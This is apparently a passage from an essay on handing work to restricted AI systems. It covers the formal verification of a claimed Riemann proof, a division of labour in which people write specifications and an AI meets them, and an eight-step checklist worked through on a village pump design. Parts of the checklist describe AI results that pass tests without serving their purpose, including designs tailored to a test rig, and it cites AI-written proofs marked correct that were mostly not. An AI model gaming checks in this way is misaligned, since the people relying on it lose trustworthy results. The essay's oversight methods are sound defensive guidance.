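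The Riemann proof shows that much can remain to be done after the formal work is finished. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November 2026, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. One mathematician has already circulated a draft that explains the methods to colleagues. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao, in a lecture, called solving problems only a means to broader ends and said that pursuing solutions blindly now harms mathematics.

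The best reply is to divide the labour. People turn a purpose into a specification, the system meets the specification, and people decide what to do with the result. Parts of mathematics already work this way. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an AI system that turns papers into Lean proofs receives a separate file containing the statements it has to prove. To explain why checking matters, the same paper reports that of 200 AI-written answers to Erdős's problems that Google DeepMind had marked as correct or incorrect, only 13 (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct".

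This arrangement can be slow because people do both the translating and the interpreting, so they may want a language model to help with either. A model that helps with the specification could again produce a persuasive but wrong translation. Using a model to explain a finished result is safer, provided that people keep the result to compare with the explanation. After Aristotle solved Erdős's problem, a mathematician used ChatGPT to turn the Lean proof into readable mathematics. A mistake in that explanation might mislead readers, but it couldn't make the theorem false.

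### A checklist, run on the village pump

Engineers can use the following steps to decide how much of a job to give a restricted system and to judge its results.

1. *Ask what the result is for, and mark the purpose words.* The engineer goes back to the nine words marked in the village's request, and asks the villagers about what it leaves out.
2. *Keep the parts that depend most on people.* She and the villagers design the handle, the spout and the concrete platform. The system designs only the cylinder, piston, valves and rods, which have to work with a shaft that moves with a stated force, stroke and rate.
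3. *Replace the remaining purpose words with quantities and tests, and record who chose each number.* The villagers choose the discharge, so she knows whom to ask if somebody wants to change it.
4. *Look for a good design that would fail and a bad one that would pass.* She gives this job to a mechanic who didn't write the specification. He points out that the test rig uses clean water, while the village's well is sandy, so a piston seal that sand would ruin in a month could pass. If he keeps finding new faults after several revisions, the job is too much like transit, and people should do the design themselves.
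5. *List the changes that the work may make to its surroundings.* She reuses the contractor's list of permissions and adds clearing silt from the bottom of the well, which the old list forbade.
6. *Remove information that the system doesn't need.* She deletes the village's name and population, since the rate, lift and running time are enough to size the cylinder. Before relying on the system, its builders test whether it can predict anything about the villagers from what is left.
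7. *Test the result in conditions that the system couldn't tailor it to.* Two workshops each make several copies. An inspector runs them in sandy water, at the highest and lowest water levels, on a rig that played no part in the design. He also checks what makes the water move, in case a pump passes only because the rig's own supply is under pressure.
8. *Let the users try it before ordering more.* The villagers use one pump through a wet season and a dry one. If they complain about a pump that meets every requirement, the engineer corrects the specification before she asks the system for another design. She also agrees on a date to ask them again what they need.
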